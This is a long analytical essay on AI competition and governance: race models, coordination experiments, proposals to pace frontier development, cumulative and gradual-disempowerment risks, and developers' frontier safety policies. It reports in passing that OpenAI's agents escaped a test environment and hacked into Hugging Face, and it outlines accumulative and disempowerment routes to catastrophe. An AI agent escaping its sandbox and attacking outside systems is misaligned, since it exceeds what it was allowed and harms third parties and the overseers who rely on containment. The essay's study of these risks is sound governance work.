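If defeat counted as a loss of 0.9, the state would have chosen the powerful version from the beginning, and the same research would have lowered the risk from 30% to 20%. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when competitors are still showing some restraint. A monitoring tool for AI agents, for example, might backfire if it led a company to give its agents access to systems that would otherwise have been off-limits. This possibility is a reason to check what developers do with a new safeguard, but it hardly justifies stopping work on safeguards.

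Stafford and colleagues also find that a closer race can be safer. If the rivals are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, the shared risk falls when it catches up, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that a smaller lead always means less safety when capabilities are public. A state that is behind may gamble on technology it doesn't yet understand, and catching up gives it a safer way to compete. If hostility is moderate or the state is far behind, it waits, and the danger comes when it catches up. Whether to help a trailing competitor or hold it back therefore depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the trailing one is, as well as on who is ahead.

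### Where the race picture fits badly

In the two-team model, one team wins and the other has nothing further to do. AI companies have so far shared a market, and coming second can still pay well. This corresponds to lower enmity in the model, where a small lead is then enough for complete safety. But when several companies deploy powerful models, each company can cause a disaster. If five companies each run an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%.

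Caution doesn't always slow a developer down either. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer and sells better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that this can turn competition into a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

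Amodei is describing the influence of Anthropic's own conduct, and he doesn't count how often rivals copied a practice or kept it up. Competition also rewards only the safety that customers and recruits care about. A car maker can charge drivers for a better airbag, but will find it harder to charge them for a bonnet that does less harm to pedestrians. The harms at issue in an AI race likewise fall mostly on outsiders. Amodei accepts that the race to the bottom is also real, and that the company leading the field, which has the most influence over its rivals' safety, also speeds up AI development.

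A third weakness is that the race happens only once. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives a condition under which the threat of retaliation can sustain restraint in a race with many rounds. Suppose that in each round two companies get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race, while a company that races alone gets 5. Each holds back until the other cheats, then races in every later round. If each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, holding back is worth an expected total of 15 and cheating 9. At 20%, cheating is worth more (5.25 against 3.75), and the two are equal at 50%.

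Restraint is easier when a race is long and the companies can see what the others are doing. It is much harder if they believe the next round will decide the race, as many of them expect AI that can build its own successors to do.

Dasdan also gives two conditions for a race to be a trap, or prisoner's dilemma: each company must do better by racing whatever the others do, and all of them must do better if everyone holds back than if everyone races. If the first condition fails because each company would rather hold back as long as the others do, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Good evidence that the others are holding back is then enough for a company to hold back too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it only makes cheating more tempting, so somebody has to punish cheating.

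Outsiders can't easily tell which game AI companies are playing, because a company in either one would call for everyone to slow down together. Companies have some room to act alone. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026 after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. But a company can defend a pause to investors more easily after an alarming accident than before one. Some companies' safety policies also allow them to loosen their safeguards if a rival moves ahead without comparable ones.

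### Nobody knows where the danger starts

Racers might stop in time if they all knew the point at which the race became catastrophic. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this experimentally with 500 students in Germany. Their subject was climate change, but the game they used would fit any danger with a threshold.

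The students played for money in groups of ten. Each could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to every member. If the group bought too few chips in total, each member lost €15. The players first announced how much they would contribute, without any obligation to keep their word, and then contributed in secret from one another. The threshold was always 150 chips on average, but in four of the five versions the players knew only the range it would come from. Ten groups played each version:

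| Threshold | What happened | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Eight groups avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four groups were certain to avoid it, and the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | No group avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | No group avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One group lowered its risk by 7%, the others not at all | 18% |

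Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a collapse between the second and third versions. To see why, suppose the group is one €1 chip short of complete safety. The chip pays its buyer €0.05, so its net cost is €0.95. With a range of 10, it lowers the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. With a range of 20, it lowers the risk by only a twentieth, which is worth €0.75, so a selfish player keeps the money even though the chip is still worth €8 to the group. The buyer breaks even at a range of 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8.

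Nobody can say within a narrow range how capable AI must become before people lose control of it, so AI developers probably face far more uncertainty than the level at which cooperation broke down in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. The experiment also gives a reason to distrust non-binding pledges, because the players' promises became less reliable just as the group needed them more. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that enforcement is needed when the threshold for a danger is uncertain, and give the example of the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

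Developers have some advantages over the students, who were anonymous, played for real only once and could not respond to a broken promise. The few leading companies deal with one another repeatedly. But the students at least agreed that there was a threshold and knew what they would lose by crossing it.

More information helped in this experiment because it was about the danger, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it was about rivals and did harm. Research showing where AI becomes dangerous could therefore make restraint much easier, but it might have to be very precise. In the experiment, every group still ended in catastrophe when the range was narrowed from 100 chips to 20, and the outcome changed when it was narrowed to 10.

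### What a pause would cost

A developer risks more by pausing when its competitors are close. Axios reports that US developers and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, where developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are catching up.

If a leading company stopped all work for three months while everyone else carried on at the same pace, it would lose all of a three-month lead or half of a six-month one. Its nearest rival may be another American company, which could also take its customers.

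If the leader slowed down, however, its followers might slow down too. Willison (2026) quotes Amodei's call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. The more the followers learn from the leader in this way, the more they would slow down when it did.

A company can also slow down without stopping. In November, Amodei proposed that a developer wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds such waits to a model of how quickly AI might speed up its own development. In this model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are short because researchers would keep working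 with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

A wait can be too short to do much for safety and still too long for one company to impose on itself. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but these waits would add a few months at most. Even so, a company that adopted the 60-day wait alone could lose about four months, which might be more than its whole lead.

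### Attempts to slow down together

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* tried to address this problem by asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists OpenAI's chief scientist and Amodei among the signatories and reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. By one rough count on the first day, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

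Asking only for preparation made the statement easier to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thought it also made the statement too weak. In comments that thezvi reprints, he objects that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security breaches to human extinction. The vagueness matters because people who agree to prepare for a slowdown but disagree about the danger will probably also disagree about when to start one.

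Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because the law may not let competitors make some of these agreements on their own. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators come first because nobody can trust an agreement to slow down without a way to check it. The evaluators could also meet one of the conditions for restraint in a repeated race by showing each company that the others are keeping their word.

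In November Amodei proposed turning this into US law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the 60- to 90-day wait. It would also let the government block risky training. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic also took some steps on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless. Even if six more generations separated today's models from a dangerous one, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

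The opposite complaint is that the proposals would do too much, and to the wrong companies. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, and the suspicion is that the leading companies want rules that newcomers can't afford to follow.

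A safety bill that Anthropic drafted would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks objected that the leading models use about 100 times as many, so the rules would also burden much smaller developers and give the richest companies an edge.

Supporters of the plan can point to Anthropic's unilateral steps, since a company that only wanted to burden its competitors would have no reason to slow itself down. But 14 days is a short time, and Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. Support from rival companies doesn't settle the question of motive either, because all the leading companies would benefit from a barrier to newcomers.

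A better reply is to change the threshold. Rules that applied only above 10²⁷ operations, or only to companies with very large revenues, would slow the leaders and leave start-ups alone. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks allowing that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. So the charge of capture is a good argument against the draft's threshold, but a much weaker one against slowing the leaders together.

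Sacks also argues that nobody is stopping the companies from slowing down now. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told them to do so without asking for anything in return, and said that product liability should keep AI companies in line, with no need for an approval regime. Telling the companies to just slow down ignores the reason they give for wanting a joint slowdown, which is that one company's restraint doesn't restrain the others. Liability at least applies to every company at once.

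A deal may not need a strong enforcer if each side has something the other wants. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal between two states in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Each state keeps to the deal because it would lose by breaking it. When the prize for winning is large, however, the deal works only if the gap between the two states falls within a certain range.

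### Each developer controls only its own speed

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the head of the company that is winning the race decide how fast it should go. But no one else has the job of setting the pace. Each developer is responsible for the safety of its own models, not for the race as a whole. According to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks has said that safety is up to the developers. That position leaves the whole problem to companies that each control only one part of it.

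Each developer has to guess at its rivals' plans. An organisation with evaluators embedded in several companies could see more, but it would have no power to slow any of them. A developer can't order a competitor to wait, and if the two agree to wait, they may break competition law. The US government could change that law or set its own limit on the pace of AI development, but it has no authority over developers in China, and talks between the two countries have not produced a joint limit.

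A company that slows down alone loses customers, and a government that slows its own companies alone may fall behind another state.

No one has to answer for the pace either. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to explain what its agents had done. But if a company moves a launch up by a month and three competitors cut their testing to keep up, none of the four has to explain why the whole field now tests less.

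## Cumulative harms: serious damage that no single use causes

Cumulative harm can come from acts that nobody would object to individually. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but after many conversations the person may find it harder to consider other explanations for the disagreement.

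### Two routes to catastrophe

Most accounts of how AI could destroy civilisation describe one sudden event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive route and contrasts it with an accumulative one. On the decisive route, a single superintelligence causes the disaster. The standard example is an AI designed to make paperclips that takes over factories and power grids and ends up turning people into paperclips too. On the accumulative route, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until a modest shock makes it collapse permanently. Greenhouse gas emissions accumulate in a similar way, with each one seeming minor.

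Kasirzadeh uses a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", to illustrate how these harms could accumulate. The name comes from the initials of its six elements. *Manipulation* has become so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible, and each successful deception makes the next one easier. *Insecurity* has grown because criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people can't tell real documents from fake ones. *Surveillance* has spread from authoritarian states to democracies and eroded *trust*. In the *economy*, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and world trade has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Constant monitoring also infringes people's *rights* to privacy and free expression.

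Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful for governments to restore order easily. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes because conditions have changed so much. Countries are too busy with their own crises to respond jointly, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

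The pathogens in this scenario play no part in the collapse. A simultaneous attack on three continents is more than a modest shock, so the scenario is partly a decisive one. Blackouts usually end with the power coming back and people returning to work, and accumulation explains why these don't.

Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. Interconnection would help a crisis spread quickly, but that doesn't mean recovery would be impossible, and the world did recover from the pandemic. The paper therefore makes a good case that accumulated damage could turn a shock into a catastrophe, but a weaker case that the catastrophe would be permanent.

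Another objection is that nobody could keep track of so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, which could give early warning of critical thresholds. But Kasirzadeh does not specify where those thresholds are, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, cooperation collapsed when the players knew the threshold only roughly.

### Institutions that no longer need people

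*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how serious damage could occur without a blackout or a sudden leap in what AI can do. It starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs workers to tax and soldiers to fight, so it has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Culture has also depended on people, because a way of life that left its followers unable to work would not have lasted long.

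Suppose a port replaces its dockers with machines. The port saves money, and the dockers lose the power to strike. Once most employers have done the same, the government gets its revenue from the companies that own the machines and has less reason to pay for schools. Officials start using AI to draft laws and decide cases because it is faster. People who no longer matter economically find it harder to win political protection, and a culture produced mostly by AI may lead them to believe they don't need any.

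*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that individually reasonable decisions to hand things over to AI could together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course. The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost any realistic means of regaining their influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes an earlier stage, in which people working with AI assistants outcompete people working alone. What these teams produce could spread because they are more efficient, even if it conflicts with human values.

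In his rough notes, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disputes that everyone would lose power. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own capital, and the income from AI's work would go to them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it. He therefore expects power to end up with a small number of people. He guesses that a world in which developers solve the technical problem of making AI do what they intend, but all humans still lose power, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

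Ownership doesn't guarantee control, though. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how the government spends it. An investment fund run by AI could likewise earn money for owners who no longer have any say in what it does. The British example also supports Davidson's argument, because kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his and was executed. In any case, most people would be little better off if power passed to a few owners instead of to AI, since institutions would still have less reason to serve them.

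Davidson also argues that a slow process leaves time to respond, with better evidence than anyone has today. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends long-term monitoring and timely adjustment for widespread risks that build up gradually. Responding later works only if someone is monitoring the harm and people still have the means to act. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers and voters lose influence with each year of waiting. Davidson adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a good thing, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. That may be true of many decisions, but people need to be able to take them back if it turns out to be false.

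*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, English farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did. Jedlička also expects countries with different institutions to take different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

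Kasirzadeh mentions resistance only as something that makes matters worse. When citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it. Jedlička is right that resistance could also slow or reverse the process, but it may not lead to a good outcome. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and thinks fear of powerful AI could cause serious conflict before such AI arrives.

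### What social media can tell us

Chatbots have been widely used for only about four years, so Li and colleagues draw on social media research to see how small effects might build up. They describe four mechanisms. *Repetition* can make an answer seem more credible. *Order* matters because a request for information can be more persuasive once the user trusts the system. *Persistence* means a system may keep using a mistaken assumption, or combine details that each reveal little into a revealing profile. Through *feedback*, each reply influences what the user asks next, which influences the next reply.

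The evidence for feedback is fairly direct. Brady and colleagues (2021) found that people who got positive responses when they expressed moral outrage on social media expressed more of it later. The study measured what people posted, though, not how angry they felt.

The evidence of harm is much more mixed. Beyens and colleagues (2020) found that social media use was associated with better well-being in some teenagers, worse well-being in others, and little or no difference in the rest. Researchers still disagree about whether social media has damaged young people's mental health overall, and an average can hide harm to a minority. If an app lowers the well-being of one user in ten by 5 points and raises everyone else's by half a point, the average falls by only 0.05 points. A survey could easily miss such a small drop, even though a tenth of users are considerably worse off.

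Studies of chatbots don't settle the matter either. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report that three weeks of talking to a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and their satisfaction with their offline social lives. Fang and colleagues (2025) found no significant effects from assigning people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already lonely. De Freitas and colleagues (2026) found that AI companions reduced loneliness, at least for a while.

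Social media is therefore a better precedent for the difficulty of measuring cumulative harm than for the harm itself. Chatbots may be even harder to study, because a feed mostly selects from existing posts, which outsiders can inspect, while a chatbot writes a new reply for one person in private. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this makes the feedback stronger.

### Is it wrong to add a harm that nobody can feel?

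If no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, it's hard to say who has done wrong. Derek Parfit raised this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the example of the harmless torturers. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) retells it with a victim wired to a machine that has a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. One switch adds too little current for the victim to feel, but all thousand together cause terrible pain. Someone who flips a switch after 777 others have done so seems to make no difference.

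Parfit answered that a harm can matter even if nobody perceives it. Kagan finds this hard to believe of pain, because pain that feels no worse doesn't seem to be worse. He argues instead that some of the switches must make a difference the victim can feel, since otherwise the victim could never get from no pain to agony. No torturer knows which switches these are, so each takes a small chance of causing a noticeable increase in pain.

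Kagan gives a simpler example of the same reasoning. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so on average each purchase adds one chicken to the number that farms raise and kill. In general, if *n* acts together cross a threshold and cause harm *B*, the expected harm of each act is *B*/*n*, its average share of the total.

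Budolfson (2018) objects in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people often know more about their chances than this calculation assumes. In Budolfson's example, a man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, each purchase should lead to about one extra shirt. But a purchase makes a difference only if it takes sales from 18,000 to 18,001, and there is almost no chance of that. The unsold shirts are a buffer that absorbs small changes in demand. Budolfson argues that meat supply chains have buffers too, and that even small buffers, if reliable, can make a single customer's effect close to zero.

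Whether a buffer has this effect depends on how the seller sets it. If the printer always made 25% more shirts than he had sold the month before, each extra sale would lead to 1.25 extra shirts. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) makes a different reply, that the best reasons for an individual not to bother are usually also reasons for the whole group not to bother. That is true of a hundred extra T-shirt buyers, who would change nothing even together. But 5,000 extra buyers would push sales past the threshold, although any one of them could have skipped the purchase without making a difference, so they would need some way of acting together.

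All this applies best to people who control one switch each, such as a chatbot's user or a manager who automates one job. A developer whose assistant serves hundreds of millions of people controls many switches. If it makes a change that leaves each user slightly more dependent on the assistant, that one decision has a large total effect, so the developer can't use the torturers' excuse.

### Why safety tools miss slow harm

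Incident reports cover specific events, so they can miss harm that builds up gradually. A hospital can report that an AI misread a scan, but its doctors may lose the ability to read scans themselves without any single event to report. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event. It concludes that much of the risk management has to happen downstream, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

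Safety tests usually look for bad answers, so the assistant that keeps reassuring a distrustful user would pass. Li and colleagues propose testing whole histories of use instead. For example, a tester could check whether an assistant expresses growing certainty about a question that is still unresolved, or uses someone's fears from one conversation to influence them in another. Simulated users can help find such patterns, but only research on real people can show whether the patterns do harm. That research may require access to very private conversations, and Li and colleagues warn against letting safety monitoring turn into unlimited surveillance.

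Regulation can miss these harms too because, as Paz observes, it tends to treat risks as attributes of AI systems and their effects as fairly local. The law also looks for a cause, usually with the strict causal test that Thompson thought excuses too many people. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 10, but five companies' products each reduce that capacity by 1.5, leaving 2.5. A shock of 3 then causes a collapse. Without any one of the products, the society could have absorbed a shock of 4, so the collapse depended on each product. If the shock is 5 instead, removing one product would not have prevented the collapse, so the larger shock gives every company an excuse.

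### How environmental law counts small effects

Environmental law has dealt with this problem for decades. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. A 1978 regulation required agencies to consider each project's effects together with those of other past, present and foreseeable projects, whoever was responsible for them. Kasirzadeh cites the Act as an example of democratic oversight because it emphasises public participation and transparent decisions.

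Such a rule makes someone describe the total but is less effective at limiting it. Suppose 200 farms each apply to take 0.5% of a river's water. For each application, the assessor could mention the other farms, conclude that this one adds very little, and recommend approval, until the river runs dry. Agencies mostly assess projects one at a time, and the Act doesn't require them to choose the least harmful option. The rule has also been politically fragile. The White House's environmental council dropped it in 2020, restored it in 2022 and withdrew all its regulations under the Act in 2025.

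A limit on the total deals with the problem more directly. Under the US Clean Water Act, states calculate how much of a pollutant a damaged river can take and divide that amount among the sources. Kagan describes a fishing village that can live off its lake indefinitely if everyone keeps to a fixed catch. But a total has to be measured before it can be limited, and there is no agreed unit for a society's dependence on AI. Rough indicators may be possible, such as the share of welfare claims that officials could still decide if the AI stopped working. Someone would have to collect the data and set a minimum share.

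### Nobody has to add up the effects

EU law makes the largest online platforms assess some of the risks that their own services pose to society, but no one has a duty to assess the combined effects of all AI services. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share their data. This would bring together much of the information needed, which is now scattered among AI companies, statistical offices and regulators. But each body could wait for another to raise the alarm, so one of them would need the job of adding up the effects.

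Parliaments have much of the authority they would need to address cumulative harms within their own countries. They can tax AI companies, require that humans make certain decisions and pay for long-term studies. But according to *Gradual Disempowerment*, people's influence over the state declines as the harm grows, so a parliament that waits for conclusive evidence may no longer have much reason to act on it.

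Companies and governments also have poor incentives to prevent these harms. AI companies earn more when users keep coming back, and a minister who slows down automation loses political support long before anyone sees the benefit. Because the damage builds slowly, it is also hard to hold anyone to account. By the time the damage is obvious, many of the people who approved the early steps will have retired, and each can truthfully say that their own step was small.

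## Leaving responsibility with the developers

A developer can correct a fault for everyone who uses its model, as in the example of the 50 hospitals, whereas each customer can only supervise its own staff. The developer also knows best how it built the model, and can act before release, when a regulator may not yet know the model exists. It can tighten its own rules in days, while parliaments can take years to pass a law.

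Many experts agree that developers should carry much of the responsibility. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

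For each risk, the experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) both had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. The experts thought that users and other people affected by AI were the most vulnerable, but held them at most moderately responsible. One expert compared this to social media, where people choose to share false stories but the platforms are the best place to intervene.

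So the panel gave developers a large share of the job, but it gave governments just as large a share.

The study's definition of responsibility has three parts: whether an actor should take the lead on a risk, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how far it contributes to the harm. These cover duty and some of the information and authority an owner needs. They leave out incentive and answerability, so a developer can score 5 and still have a strong incentive not to act. Saeri and colleagues themselves conclude that voluntary action won't be enough, because caution puts a developer at a disadvantage.

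The experts put the chance that competitive races would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. With "pragmatic" measures against AI risks, their estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. But this scenario assumed that both companies and governments would act, and Saeri and colleagues deliberately described it only briefly, so one expert may have been picturing voluntary audits and another an international treaty. We therefore can't infer from the 7% how much developers could achieve alone.

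The 16.6% also calls for caution. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, who often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. Experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues, and 79% of the panelists came from Europe or North America. They rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. The figure is good evidence that specialists take races seriously, but it is not precise to a tenth of a percentage point. The ratings of responsibility depend partly on views about who ought to act, so further data might not settle a disagreement about them.

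### From a capability threshold to a decision

The leading developers have described how they intend to meet this responsibility in frontier safety policies, which are published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

Suppose a developer worries that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer first sets a capability threshold, which describes the ability that would make the model dangerous, such as giving substantial help to a person with only basic scientific training. Testers then look for signs of that ability in each new model. If they find it, or can't rule it out, the model needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions and better protection against theft. Finally, managers decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model.

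In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it switched on stricter protections before releasing the model. The policy did change what the company did, but the case doesn't show whether it would have held back a launch, because Anthropic had the protections ready and released the model.

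Deciding in advance how much risk to accept is an ordinary part of risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes five stages: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, evaluating them and reducing them. An organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage and later compares its findings with them. Ziosi and colleagues argue that the safety practices emerging at frontier developers often don't fit this framework and may even undermine it. For example, a capability threshold describes what a model can do, not how likely the model is to cause harm or how bad the harm would be. Two developers with the same threshold could therefore accept very different amounts of risk.

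A bigger problem for system-level risks is that each policy covers only one company's models. If two developers' models both misread the same medical scans, neither company's tests will reveal that hospitals are using one to check the other. A developer also can't easily test how its agents will behave among thousands of agents from other companies, whose instructions it can't see.

Safety policies may also not cover society-wide effects because they are triggered by dangerous abilities, and a model can make millions of people slightly more dependent on it without having any. Developers also disagree about whether to include some of the abilities that are relevant. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its policy tracks and left it to its other rules on how models behave and what customers may do with them. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.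 Either choice may be defensible for one company, but nobody is responsible for checking what the policies cover collectively.

### When a rival moves first

Several policies have allowed a developer to relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

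Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause in a footnote. Anthropic wrote that if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it lowered them, the company promised to acknowledge how dangerous the situation was and to press the US government for regulation.

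Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended safeguards for the whole industry, but made the company's own use of them depend on whether other developers used them too. Meta's threshold depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so Meta's model might never reach it if a rival's model already made the attack possible.

These clauses make the most sense for deliberate misuse. A terrorist will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so if one developer has released a capable model with none, strict safeguards on the others may achieve little. The clauses make less sense for accidents, because one company's carelessness doesn't make another company's model safer. Suppose each of two companies has a 1% chance of a serious accident with its safeguards and a 5% chance without them. If one company drops its safeguards, the chance of at least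 one accident is about 6%. If the second company then does the same, the chance rises to nearly 10%.

Anthropic's footnote also resembles the excuse that Thompson found in large organisations, "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". Every developer after the first can say that it adds little to the total risk. OpenAI's conditions partly address this, because a company that has to stay safer than its rival can't lower its safeguards to the rival's level. But if every developer had the same clause, they could all end up only slightly safer than the most careless one. Each would also decide for itself whether its rival's safeguards were comparable, probably without having seen how they work.

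### Seoul, and Anthropic's change of policy

Most of these policies followed from a promise that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Each company agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level. The promise made no exception for cases where a competitor went ahead regardless, but several of the resulting policies did.

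By March 2025, a month after the deadline, 12 companies had published policies, according to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. All 12 had signed in Seoul, so 60% of the signatories had met the most basic part of the commitment. The eight that had not included France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. This can also affect other companies' models, because under a rival clause one developer without safeguards can give the others a reason to relax theirs.

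The policy that xAI published in February 2025 was a draft that applied only to future models. The company promised a final version within three months and missed that deadline. Nobody had the power to penalise xAI for being late or the other eight companies for publishing nothing.

Anthropic had gone further than most developers by committing in its 2023 policy to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors raced ahead. The company thought that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against a determined foreign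 state, also required more than one company could provide alone.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. It would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Chris Painter of METR thought the change was understandable, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that raises alarm. Critics can also object that a commitment to pause is only needed when a company has a lot to lose by pausing. If the company drops the commitment at that point, the commitment did little more than describe what the company was willing to do when it had nothing to lose.

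In Anthropic's defence, an honest statement of what it will do is better than a promise it expects to break. A strict promise also gives managers a motive to decide that a model hasn't reached the threshold. Anthropic's condition about leading the race makes some sense too, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model a team with a large lead can be careful and still win. But Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead. A company that wants to keep going can say the race is close, which will often be true when it has several strong competitors.

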